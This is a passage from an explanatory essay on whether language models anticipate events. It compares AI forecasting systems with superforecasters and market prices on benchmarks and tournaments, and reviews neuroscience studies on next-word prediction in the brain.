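Lower scores are better under this rule, and forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If the true chance is 7%, a forecast of 7% has an expected score of 0.065, while a forecast of 1% has an expected score of 0.069. This difference is tiny compared with the effect of luck on a single outcome, so researchers need many questions to tell whether a forecaster is skilled or just lucky.

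### The comparison with superforecasters

Superforecasters, people with exceptional records of predicting world events, are the human standard. Looking 300 days ahead, they can distinguish events that will happen from those that won't as reliably as ordinary forecasters looking 60 days ahead, according to 2015 research described in Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

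ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with these people. As Epoch AI notes, its questions cover only events whose outcomes nobody yet knows, so the answers can't be in a model's training data. Half the questions in each round, such as those about share prices, come from databases. The other half come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and similar forecasting platforms.

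In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, splits a question into smaller ones, searches for current information and has several language models make forecasts. Another model then reviews their reasoning. The p-value for the system's difference from the superforecasters was 0.41, which means a gap this large would often arise by chance between equally accurate forecasters. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the p-values were between 0.14 and 0.16.

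Failing to find a difference doesn't prove that there is none. The comparison also rests on little human data. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), by a pseudonymous analyst, reports that 39 superforecasters made a single round of forecasts in July 2024, and that only 57 of their market questions had resolved by August 2026. No AI system in the comparison answered those questions, so the result depends on a statistical adjustment for how hard each question was. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable with time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

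Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts, and research shows that teams do better. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the objection is sound. ForecastBench shows that AI systems have roughly matched what these superforecasters achieved in 2024 working largely alone, which is less than they can achieve at their best.

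### Predicting events or repeating the market

A market price reflects what many people believe, so a system that copies it is predicting what people would say, in almost exactly Sutton's sense. Forecasters on ForecastBench usually see the price when they answer a market question, and Good Judgment notes that the forecasts of one earlier model, GPT-4.5, correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was given.

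Dominus calculated how well a forecaster would score by copying. ForecastBench converts Brier scores into an index:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √B)

B is the average Brier score after the adjustment for difficulty. Perfect forecasts score 100, and always answering 50% scores 50. The results for market questions in August 2026 were:

| Forecaster | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| Always answers 50% | 50 |
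| ForecastBench's own baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models with the price | 68.1 |
| Copies the price shown | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's best system | 76.6 |

ForecastBench's baseline models are ordinary language models run without access to news. Their results support Sutton more than anything in the public argument about superforecasters does. With only the question and what they had learned in training, they did hardly better than someone who always answers 50%. They improved greatly when they were also given the market price, but would have done better still by repeating that price as their forecast. Part of the reason is that about half the questions were already nearly settled when the models received them, in a direction that someone reading the news could see but a model with old training data could not.

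The best systems may add something of their own to the market price, but the evidence is weaker than the gap of nearly six points at the top of the table suggests. Dominus compared 527 forecasters with the market price on the day the forecasts were due, which was ten days newer than the price they had seen. 442 of them did significantly worse. Cassi's system and the superforecasters did better, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017, but with so many forecasters, a few will look good by luck. After he corrected for this, none of the 527 reliably beat the market.

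Dominus argues that the correction isn't needed for these two, because other people had singled them out before his analysis. That is reasonable for the superforecasters. But the institute had singled out Cassi because it was already at the top of the same leaderboard, so its p-value is probably partly due to luck.

Good Judgment also describes a test by the Financial Times, which had an AI system predict the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024. The system did only as well as the market, and according to its written reasoning, it relied heavily on market-based figures. Before the September 2025 decision, the superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100%, the market-implied chance was in the low 90s, and the AI's estimate fell below 90% for a time. The Fed did cut rates, but one correct forecast can't show that the superforecasters' certainty was justified.

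Some companies claim to beat the market with real money. Hindustan Times reports that FutureSearch made 6% on $100,000 in about three months by betting where its AI disagreed with the prices on Kalshi, a prediction market. A founder of another company, Preseen, turned $35 into $1.94 million there in seven months. A profit that large is hard to make by copying prices. But it was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, and when enough people bet, somebody will have an extraordinary record by chance. FutureSearch's smaller gain is too recent to prove much either way.

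### Tournaments

On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. Hundreds of entrants in this open competition forecast events over about four months, such as the price of oil or the spread of a virus. An Economist article reprinted by Hindustan Times reports that AI systems also came second and fifth, and Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* also reports that AI took the top two places. One man in Texas built the winning system, spending less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

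Anyone may enter the cup, so it is not a contest against the world's best forecasters. It also rewards those who stay close to the truth for longest, which favours a program that can check the news every day over people who may tire of doing so. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with Preseen calls such successes "more like exhibition results" than strict head-to-head contests.

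Metaculus runs a stricter comparison between its ten professional forecasters, known as Pros, and a team of the ten best bots, on the same unresolved questions. Zero means that the teams did equally well, and a negative score means that the Pros won. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the full series:

| Season | Bot team's score | Statistically significant lead for the Pros |
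|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The bots almost closed the gap with the Pros between mid-2025 and spring 2026. *FutureEval Spring Results* gives a 95% confidence interval of −4.87 to 2.37 for spring 2026, entirely above the interval for the second quarter of 2025. In summer 2026, four of the ten Pros each still did better than every bot. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so only the best bots are close to the Pros.

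This series and ForecastBench together refute the strongest version of Sutton's claim. Systems built on language models can predict what will happen, and over a few months they do so about as well as skilled people. How they do it matters for the rest of his argument.

### Answers that leak into the test

Waiting for events takes time, so many researchers use backtesting, in which a model forecasts questions that have already resolved and has to answer as though it didn't know the outcome. This is much less reliable than a live test. The answer may have been in the training data. A search may also reveal it, through an article with the wrong date or an old web page that somebody updated after the event.

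Asking the model to ignore what it knows doesn't solve the problem. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment in which models were told to pretend they didn't know the outcomes. Brier scores differed by 52% between pretending not to know and actually not knowing.

The same review describes an early claim that a language model had beaten a crowd of human forecasters on 177 past questions, with a Brier score of 0.0934 against the crowd's 0.0952. But the model scored 0.0999 before the researchers recalibrated its probabilities, and they did not recalibrate the crowd's. The result also did not hold on other questions.

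*AIA Forecaster* (2025) makes the more careful claim that its system's accuracy on ForecastBench was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. In the backtest, the system's Brier score was 0.108 and the superforecasters' was 0.111, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. The system's developers found leaked information in only 1.65% of search results, but one leaked result can give away the answer to a question. In a live test on 64 questions, the system scored 0.100. The developers compared this score with that of market prices rather than superforecasters, and said 64 questions were too few to distinguish the system's accuracy from the market's.

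Whether these early claims were right matters less now, because by the summer of 2026 AI systems had come close to the best human forecasters in live tests, on questions whose answers could not have leaked.

### What search and training on outcomes contribute

Much of the forecasting skill comes from search. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that the *AIA Forecaster*'s Brier score became 3.6 times as high when its developers turned off search in a live test. If the baseline was its score of 0.100 on the 64 live questions, the score without search was about 0.36. That is much worse than the 0.25 it would get by always answering 50%, and a score that bad requires confident forecasts that turn out wrong.

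The rest of the scaffold matters less than the model inside it. In Metaculus's first four seasons, simple bots that used one of the newest models could finish in the top five. By autumn 2025, nearly all the bot makers who answered a Metaculus survey were using such models, and the scaffold began to make a visible difference. *AI forecasting in 2026* estimates that a good scaffold helps about as much as nine months of progress in the models. These models had all gone through reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, so their success doesn't show what next-token prediction alone can do.

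Developers can also train a model on outcomes. The model forecasts questions that have already resolved, without access to later information, and is rewarded for accurate probabilities. This answers Sutton's objection about ground truth, because the forecasts are scored against what happened. Mantic, a British company, trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b this way and raised its score on Metaculus questions from 38.6 to 45.8, level with Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Foresight-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, achieved a better Brier score (0.179) than a general model with 235 billion parameters (0.211).

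Training on outcomes has produced real but limited gains. None of the smaller models trained this way matched the best general models of the time, and some of the evidence comes from backtests. Patel explains that learning from outcomes is slow because a model may write tens of thousands of tokens before it receives a result containing about one bit of information, whereas training on ordinary text provides a correction at every token. This supports his view that imitation and experience work best together, since a model that had learned nothing from text could not read the questions.

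The successful systems have part of what Sutton wanted, since they search for information about the world and some have learned from the outcomes of their predictions. His claim fits a pretrained model on its own much better than it fits the systems that win tournaments.

### "If you do this, what will happen?"

Most forecasting questions are about whether something will happen, but Sutton defines a world model by its ability to predict what will happen if somebody takes a particular action. A forecaster could be good at the first kind of prediction without being good at the second. For instance, it might predict from the polls that a government will lose an election, but not whether cutting taxes would prevent the loss.

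Alexander, in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that the Forecasting Research Institute had tested language models about a year earlier on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. The models did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions and did not seem to fully understand what a conditional question was. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters.

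Even a correct conditional forecast may not show the effect of an action. Suppose a bad economy makes voters choose the opposition and then lasts another year. A forecaster could correctly say that the economy is more likely to be bad if the opposition wins, although the opposition did nothing to cause it. In the real world, we never see what would have happened under the other government. Researchers at the institute are therefore using Freeciv, a strategy game in which they can return to a saved position, change one thing and play on. Within the game, this comes close to testing what Sutton means by a world model.

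Static pattern recognition should also have trouble when the future differs from the past. Alexander says good forecasters usually start from how often such things have happened and then adjust slightly. This method has worked badly for progress in AI, which the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, that year. These errors suggest that the models' good results depend partly on most things continuing much as before. They don't show that the models lack an ability people have, since people made the same errors.

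Very little is known about how well AI systems predict events many years ahead. The systems that can compete with skilled human forecasters are too new for anyone to have checked their long-range predictions.

### Surprise and fixed weights

Sutton's claim about surprise doesn't separate whether a language model is surprised from whether surprise changes it. Surprise is easy to measure, as it is in video models, because a language model's loss is higher on a token it didn't expect. A higher loss generally causes a larger change to the weights during pretraining, but the weights don't change during a conversation.

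But a system with fixed weights can still change its predictions. Suppose there are two kinds of bag. In one kind, 80% of the balls are red and the rest blue, and in the other, 20% are red. Somebody picks a bag at random and draws balls from it, putting each one back. Before the first draw, the chance of red is 0.5. After three reds in a row, the chance that this is the mostly red bag is

0.8³ / (0.8³ + 0.2³) ≈ 0.985

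and the chance that the next ball will be red has risen to about 0.79. The formula is the same as at the start, and only its input has changed. A transformer's weights work like the formula in this respect, because they determine how the model responds to the text so far, and the text so far keeps growing.

Trained language models do adjust in this way. In the experiment by Balcells and colleagues, the models' predictions of artificial sequences improved as the prompt grew longer. Sutton is therefore wrong if he means that nothing changes when events differ from what the model expected, though the improvement was slow and limited.

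A fixed formula also can't identify a kind of bag it doesn't include. Suppose a bag is of a third kind, with equal numbers of red and blue balls. The formula allows only for the original two kinds, so its estimate will keep shifting between them and never settle on half red unless somebody changes the formula. A language model's weights allow for vastly more than two possibilities, but training has still set the limits of what the model can learn from its context.

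Sutton's case in 2026 rests on this kind of limit. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interviewer pointed out that chatbots already store memories about their users and learn from context, and Sutton answered that their weights never change. He and Javed, his co-founder at Oak Lab, argue from what they call the big world hypothesis. The world is so much more complex than any agent that no amount of training beforehand can cover it, so an agent has to keep learning about the part of the world it is in. A new employee, for example, learns what their particular clients like, which may differ from what the average client likes.

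A language model can do some of this without changing its weights. If a clerk tells it on Monday that a client hates telephone calls, it can suggest an email on Tuesday, as long as Monday's conversation is still in its context window or in a file it can read. But every lesson has to be expressed as text, which the model has to find and read again each time. The lesson doesn't become a skill, as it would for a clerk who had dealt with the client for a year. Patel agrees that this is a serious gap. He suggests that a model could learn to start its own further training when a problem doesn't fit into its context window, though he doesn't claim to know whether that would work.

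Fixed weights limit forecasting less than Sutton suggests. A bot can read this morning's news and revise yesterday's probability, and the tournament results show that the best bots do this well. Retraining on recent data also moves the training cutoff forward, but only when a developer decides to retrain.

### Elapsed time

Fixed weights also leave a model without a sense of how much time has passed. Its input is a sequence of tokens, and a token's position in that sequence does not measure time. Suppose a user writes "I've just put the eggs on to boil" and later asks "Should I take them off?" A person in the kitchen would know without looking at a clock whether two minutes or an hour had passed, but the model receives the same text in either case.

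Anticipating events requires knowing the current date, and forecasting bots sometimes get this wrong. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that bot makers told Metaculus their systems would mistake an open question for one already decided, then give a nearly certain forecast. The bot makers also found confusion about dates in their bots' logs. The review recommends explicitly checking whether a question is still open.

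A program can supply the missing information by adding the date and time to each message, and an agent can check the computer's clock. To test whether the model uses this information, a researcher could send the same conversation about the eggs with the two messages three minutes apart and then thirty minutes apart, and see whether the advice changes. A harder test would leave out the times and mention that the kettle has since boiled and the news has come on the radio, so the model would have to estimate how long the eggs had been in the pan.

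## Comparisons with prediction in the human brain

Neuroscientists have found in many studies that activity inside language models matches brain activity recorded while people listen to stories, but it is much less clear that prediction is the reason for the match. Some researchers see the match as evidence that both work by looking ahead. They argue that the brain constantly predicts what it will hear next, just as language models learn by predicting the next token. If they are right, the models might share the forward-looking principle that Hawkins attributed to the neocortex.

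### How researchers measure a match

A hidden state and a brain recording are both lists of numbers, but nobody knows in advance which numbers correspond. Researchers therefore fit a regression. They run a language model on the transcript of a story and collect a hidden state x for each word. For one place in the brain and one moment relative to the start of each word, they look for a list of weights w that brings

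predicted signal = w · x

as close as possible to the recorded signal. They fit the weights on most of the words and test them on the rest. The correlation between the predicted and recorded signals for these unseen words is the brain score.

This works like a linear probe, except that the hidden state predicts a brain signal instead of a property of the text. Brain recordings are noisy, so even good scores are low. *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain* (Caucheteux, Gramfort and King, 2023) reports a highest average score of 0.23 with GPT-2, about 60% of the estimated maximum given the noise.

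### Signals before a word begins

If the brain predicts words, its activity should contain information about a word before the word begins. *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models* (Goldstein, Zada and colleagues, 2022) tested this in nine people with epilepsy who already had electrodes on the surface of their brains for medical reasons. Recording from these electrodes, a method called electrocorticography (ECoG), can time brain activity to within milliseconds. The patients listened to a 30-minute podcast and were not asked to predict anything.

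The main test used a fixed vector for each word, based on the words it usually occurs with, instead of a hidden state. The brain score peaked 150 to 200 milliseconds after a word began, but it was already above chance 800 milliseconds before the word began. Smoothing the recordings could have made activity appear at most 93 milliseconds earlier than it occurred, so it can't explain the early score.

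People can predict words when asked. In a separate experiment, volunteers guessed each word of the podcast from the words before it and were right 28% of the time. The words they found easy to predict were mostly easy for GPT-2 too, with a correlation of 0.79. The brain recordings were meant to show that people also predict words spontaneously.

Goldstein and colleagues ran several controls because one word can help predict the next. The early signal remained when they replaced the vectors with random ones that carried no meaning, and when they also removed word pairs that occurred more than once. It also contained information about the next word beyond what the previous word's vector provided. Their most persuasive control used words that GPT-2 had failed to predict. Brain activity before such a word fitted GPT-2's wrong guess, while activity afterwards fitted the word people heard.

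### Words further ahead

Caucheteux and colleagues looked for predictions over a longer range. They used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) recordings of 304 people listening to stories for an average of 26 minutes. fMRI tracks slow changes in blood oxygen, and these recordings had one scan every 1.5 seconds. They first predicted the brain signal from GPT-2's hidden state for the current word. They then added its hidden states for seven later words and measured how much the prediction improved.

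The gain was largest when the last of the seven was eight words ahead, or about 3.15 seconds of speech. It averaged 23%, plus or minus 9 percentage points across individuals. Frontal and parietal areas, which are associated with planning and abstract thought, seemed to predict further ahead than areas more directly involved in hearing. The gain was similar but smaller with words generated by GPT-2, so the effect didn't depend on using the words that actually followed.

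This result, if correct, poses a problem for the claim that models and brains share a principle. If GPT-2's hidden state for the current word already represented the coming words as the brain does, adding representations of those words would have improved the fit to brain activity only slightly. Caucheteux and colleagues conclude that the brain predicts further ahead, and more abstractly, than language models do. When they trained GPT-2 to predict a representation of the word eight places ahead as well as the next token, its fit to activity in frontal and parietal areas improved by just over 2%.

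### Useful features as an alternative explanation

Antonello and Huth (2024), in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, doubt that such results support predictive coding, the theory that the brain learns by predicting its input and correcting its errors. They took 97 representations of text from language models, translation systems and programs that label grammar, and compared each with fMRI recordings of five people. The better a representation predicted the next word, the better it fitted the recordings, with a correlation of 0.847.

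Two other measures tracked brain fit about as well. Brain fit correlated at 0.864 with how well a representation could predict the other 96, and at 0.780 with how well it could predict the hidden states of a program that translates English into German. None of the listeners spoke fluent German, so they were unlikely to be translating the podcast. Antonello and Huth suggest that representations rich in grammar and meaning do well on all these measures, and that next-word prediction is only one way to learn them.

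Antonello and Huth also found that GPT-2's ninth layer fitted brain activity better than its twelfth and last, although the last layer is the best at predicting the next word. Adding the twelfth layer to the ninth did not improve the fit anywhere in the cortex. This is weaker evidence than the comparison with German, because the last layer specialises in the exact next token, and a brain that predicts the general meaning of what comes next could well resemble a middle layer. Antonello and Huth find this idea plausible, but they want its supporters to say what result would count against it. They don't treat their own results as evidence against predictive coding.

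Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello (2026), in *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models*, tested the alternative more directly. They measured each layer's intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of independent quantities needed to describe how its hidden states vary. Across the layers of six language models, intrinsic dimension correlated at 0.88 with the fit to fMRI and 0.83 with the fit to ECoG. Error in predicting the next token correlated at only −0.63 and −0.31. When they included speech models and considered both measures together, intrinsic dimension accounted for the whole relationship with fMRI, and its effect for ECoG was about four times as large as that of prediction error.

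Intrinsic dimension measures how rich a layer's features are but not what they represent, so some of them could concern later words. Even so, the study makes it hard to conclude that a good brain score comes from prediction. Next-token training is still important in this account, because predicting text is demanding enough to make a model learn these features.

### Apparent prediction in things that cannot predict

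Goldstein and colleagues' early signal needs a different explanation because it concerns timing. Suppose a listener is hearing "Sherlock" and the next word is "Holmes". Because "Sherlock" usually comes just before "Holmes", a regression can use the vector for "Holmes" to predict the brain's response to "Sherlock". The brain will then seem to be responding to "Holmes" before the listener hears it.

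For example, suppose a single number describes each word, the numbers of neighbouring words have a correlation of 0.5, and the brain responds only to the word it is hearing. If that response has a correlation of 0.2 with the current word's number, it will also have a correlation of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 with the next word's number.

In *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding*, Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues (2026) tested this by running the same analysis on things that can't predict anything. They first reproduced the early signal in magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. As in the ECoG study, the signal was stronger before predictable words. They then replaced the brain recordings with the fixed vectors of the words being spoken at each moment, and then with the sound of the speech.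 The early signal and its increase before predictable words appeared again in both cases, including with the podcast that Goldstein and colleagues had used.

A sound recording has no expectations, so neither effect proves that a listener has any. Schönmann and colleagues tried two standard corrections. They removed repeated word pairs, and in another test they subtracted from each word's vector everything that the previous word's vector could predict. After either correction, the vectors still predicted the earlier sounds. The subtraction changes only the vectors, and the sound still follows the patterns of the language, so the regression can relearn the connection.

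This objection also applies to Goldstein and colleagues' result with wrong guesses, even though the guessed word never came. GPT-2 makes its guess from the preceding words, so the guess is related to them, and a regression could use that relationship to predict the brain's response to the words already heard.

Azizpour, Westner and colleagues (2024), in *Reassessing prediction in the brain*, studied the early signal in MEG recordings and in the original ECoG data. The signal remained after they removed the influence of the eight previous words from each vector, so they concluded that correlations between neighbouring words couldn't explain it. Schönmann and colleagues' test on speech sounds shows why that conclusion doesn't follow.

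Azizpour and colleagues' other tests are more informative. If the brain activates a word's representation in advance, a regression fitted to activity after the word begins should also work on activity before it. A regression fitted 300 milliseconds after the word began worked no earlier than about 400 milliseconds before it. Most of the early signal did not match the later signal, though the brain might represent an expected word differently from one it is hearing. The overlap disappeared when the researchers removed from the early activity everything it shared with the later activity, but this would also remove genuine prediction, so it doesn't show that the overlap was spurious.

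Azizpour and colleagues then repeated Caucheteux and colleagues' test with MEG and ECoG. Adding the next word's vector improved the brain score only about 250 milliseconds after the current word began, when listeners would usually have started to hear the next one. Adding earlier words improved it immediately, so the recordings showed memory of past words but no sign of upcoming ones. They suggest that fMRI, which is slower, may pick up expectations about general meaning instead of particular words. If so, the 23% gain could still partly reflect prediction.

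Some researchers still treat next-word prediction as something brains and language models share. *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain* (2025) lists it among the principles for which researchers have begun to find counterparts in the brain. But stricter comparisons have made even the basic match between brains and models look less uniform. *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension* (2026) retained only 67 of 432 comparisons after matched controls. In all three datasets, participants' average gains over a simple baseline were too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

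The remaining evidence for prediction comes mainly from brain responses after a word. A word's surprisal is a language model's loss on that word. *Independent-Component-Based Encoding Models of Brain Activity During Story Comprehension* (2026) found that surprisal still predicted activity in the brain's language network after allowing for the rate of speech. This could be because the brain had expected another word, or because it had expected nothing but had trouble fitting an unusual word into the sentence. Schönmann and colleagues point out that surprisal began as a measure of that kind of difficulty.

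### Alexander's argument about levels

Scott Alexander reaches a similar comparison without relying on brain scores. In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026), he argues that people who call a language model "just a next-token predictor" confuse the process that shaped it with what it does now. People are "next-sense-datum" predictors at the same level, he says, because the brain learns by predicting what the senses will report next. His comparison has four levels:

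| Level | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| What designed the learner | Evolution, which favoured survival and reproduction | AI companies, which want profit |
| How it learns | Predicting the next sensation | Predicting the next token |
| What learning produces | A model of the world, used in ordinary thought | Probably also a model of the world |
| How the machinery does it | Strange geometric patterns in nerve cells, such as those that track location | Strange geometric patterns in hidden states, such as those that track the length of a line |

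Evolution shaped the brain for reproduction, but someone doing arithmetic isn't thinking about reproduction. Alexander argues that, similarly, a model trained to predict tokens needn't solve a mathematics problem by working out which tokens tend to occur together. He cites Anthropic's study of how Claude predicts line breaks as an example. Claude represents its position in the line as a point on a helix in six dimensions and compares positions by rotating the helix. Next-token training produced this method, but nobody could have deduced it from the training objective.

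This is a good reply to anyone who infers from the training objective alone that a model can't anticipate. It holds even if predictive coding is wrong, because the example of evolution is enough to support it. But it doesn't show that models do anticipate. Next-token prediction also produced networks that failed to choose the correct first turn in a star-shaped graph, so we still have to look at what a particular network learned.

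Alexander's other claim, that people and models learn in nearly the same way, does depend on predictive coding. He calls the two kinds of learning "very close (not exact)" analogues and says he is simplifying. Antonello (2026), in *Does the brain really know what word is coming next?*, describes predictive coding as one of several theories of how the brain learns, though a prominent one. Alexander's claim may be right, but the recordings made before words begin give it little support.

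### Predicting the results of one's own movements

What a person senses next depends partly on what they do, which the comparison between tokens and sensations leaves out. The two predictions can be written as:

Language model: p(next token | tokens so far)

Moving animal: p(next sensation | sensations so far, movement chosen)

The extra term lets an animal predict what would happen if it moved differently. In Microsoft Research's *Will machines ever be intelligent?* (2026), the host, Doug Burger, recalls an example from one of Hawkins's books. Someone repairs a basement step that has always been a few inches off. The next time they go down, their foot lands earlier or later than expected and they nearly fall. By the third or fourth time, they hardly notice the change. The brain had predicted the result of the movement, including its timing, and corrected the prediction within a few attempts.

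Subutai Ahmad, Hawkins's colleague at Numenta, adds that people learn such things without disturbing the rest of what they know, which he considers very different from how today's AI models learn. Sutton also holds that a system must keep learning from its own experience. Proponents of active inference, a theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, tie prediction even more closely to movement. They hold that the brain also acts to make its predictions come true. On this account, to raise an arm, the brain predicts how a raised arm will feel, and the muscles move until the sensation matches the prediction.

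A language model learns something about actions from text. A recipe may say that milk boils over if the cook leaves it on the heat, and a model that learns to predict this sentence has learned an action and its result. But the model did not take that action, and during pretraining it could not take any action to test what it had learned. Agents that run code and read the output come closer to learning from their own actions, though their weights stay fixed while they do this.

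The brain studies can't show how much this difference matters, because their participants listened to stories they could not change. The experiments therefore covered only the part of human prediction that is most like a language model's task.

### What brain recordings can show about mechanism

A high brain score shows that a simple formula can predict brain activity fairly well from a model's hidden states. The two systems may still compute in different ways, as Goldstein and colleagues stress. A transformer processes many words in parallel, while the brain largely processes them one by one, so even if the brain learns by predicting words, it probably does so differently.

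Proof that the brain predicts also wouldn't establish whether a language model does. The match between them could arise because both need grammar and meaning to follow a story. Much better evidence comes from experiments on the model itself, such as the one in which suppressing "rabbit" changed the words leading up to the rhyme.

Antonello calls for experiments on the brain that test causes too. Researchers could start by keeping the sound the same and changing only what listeners expect. Suppose two groups hear "She walked slowly towards the bank". One group has been told that the story is about fishing, and the other that it is about a robbery. Correlations between neighbouring words couldn't explain a difference in brain activity before "bank", because both groups hear the same words. The difference could still come from remembering what they were told. To show that it was a prediction,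 researchers would have to change the activity itself, perhaps by stimulating the brain, and see whether the listener then expected a different word.
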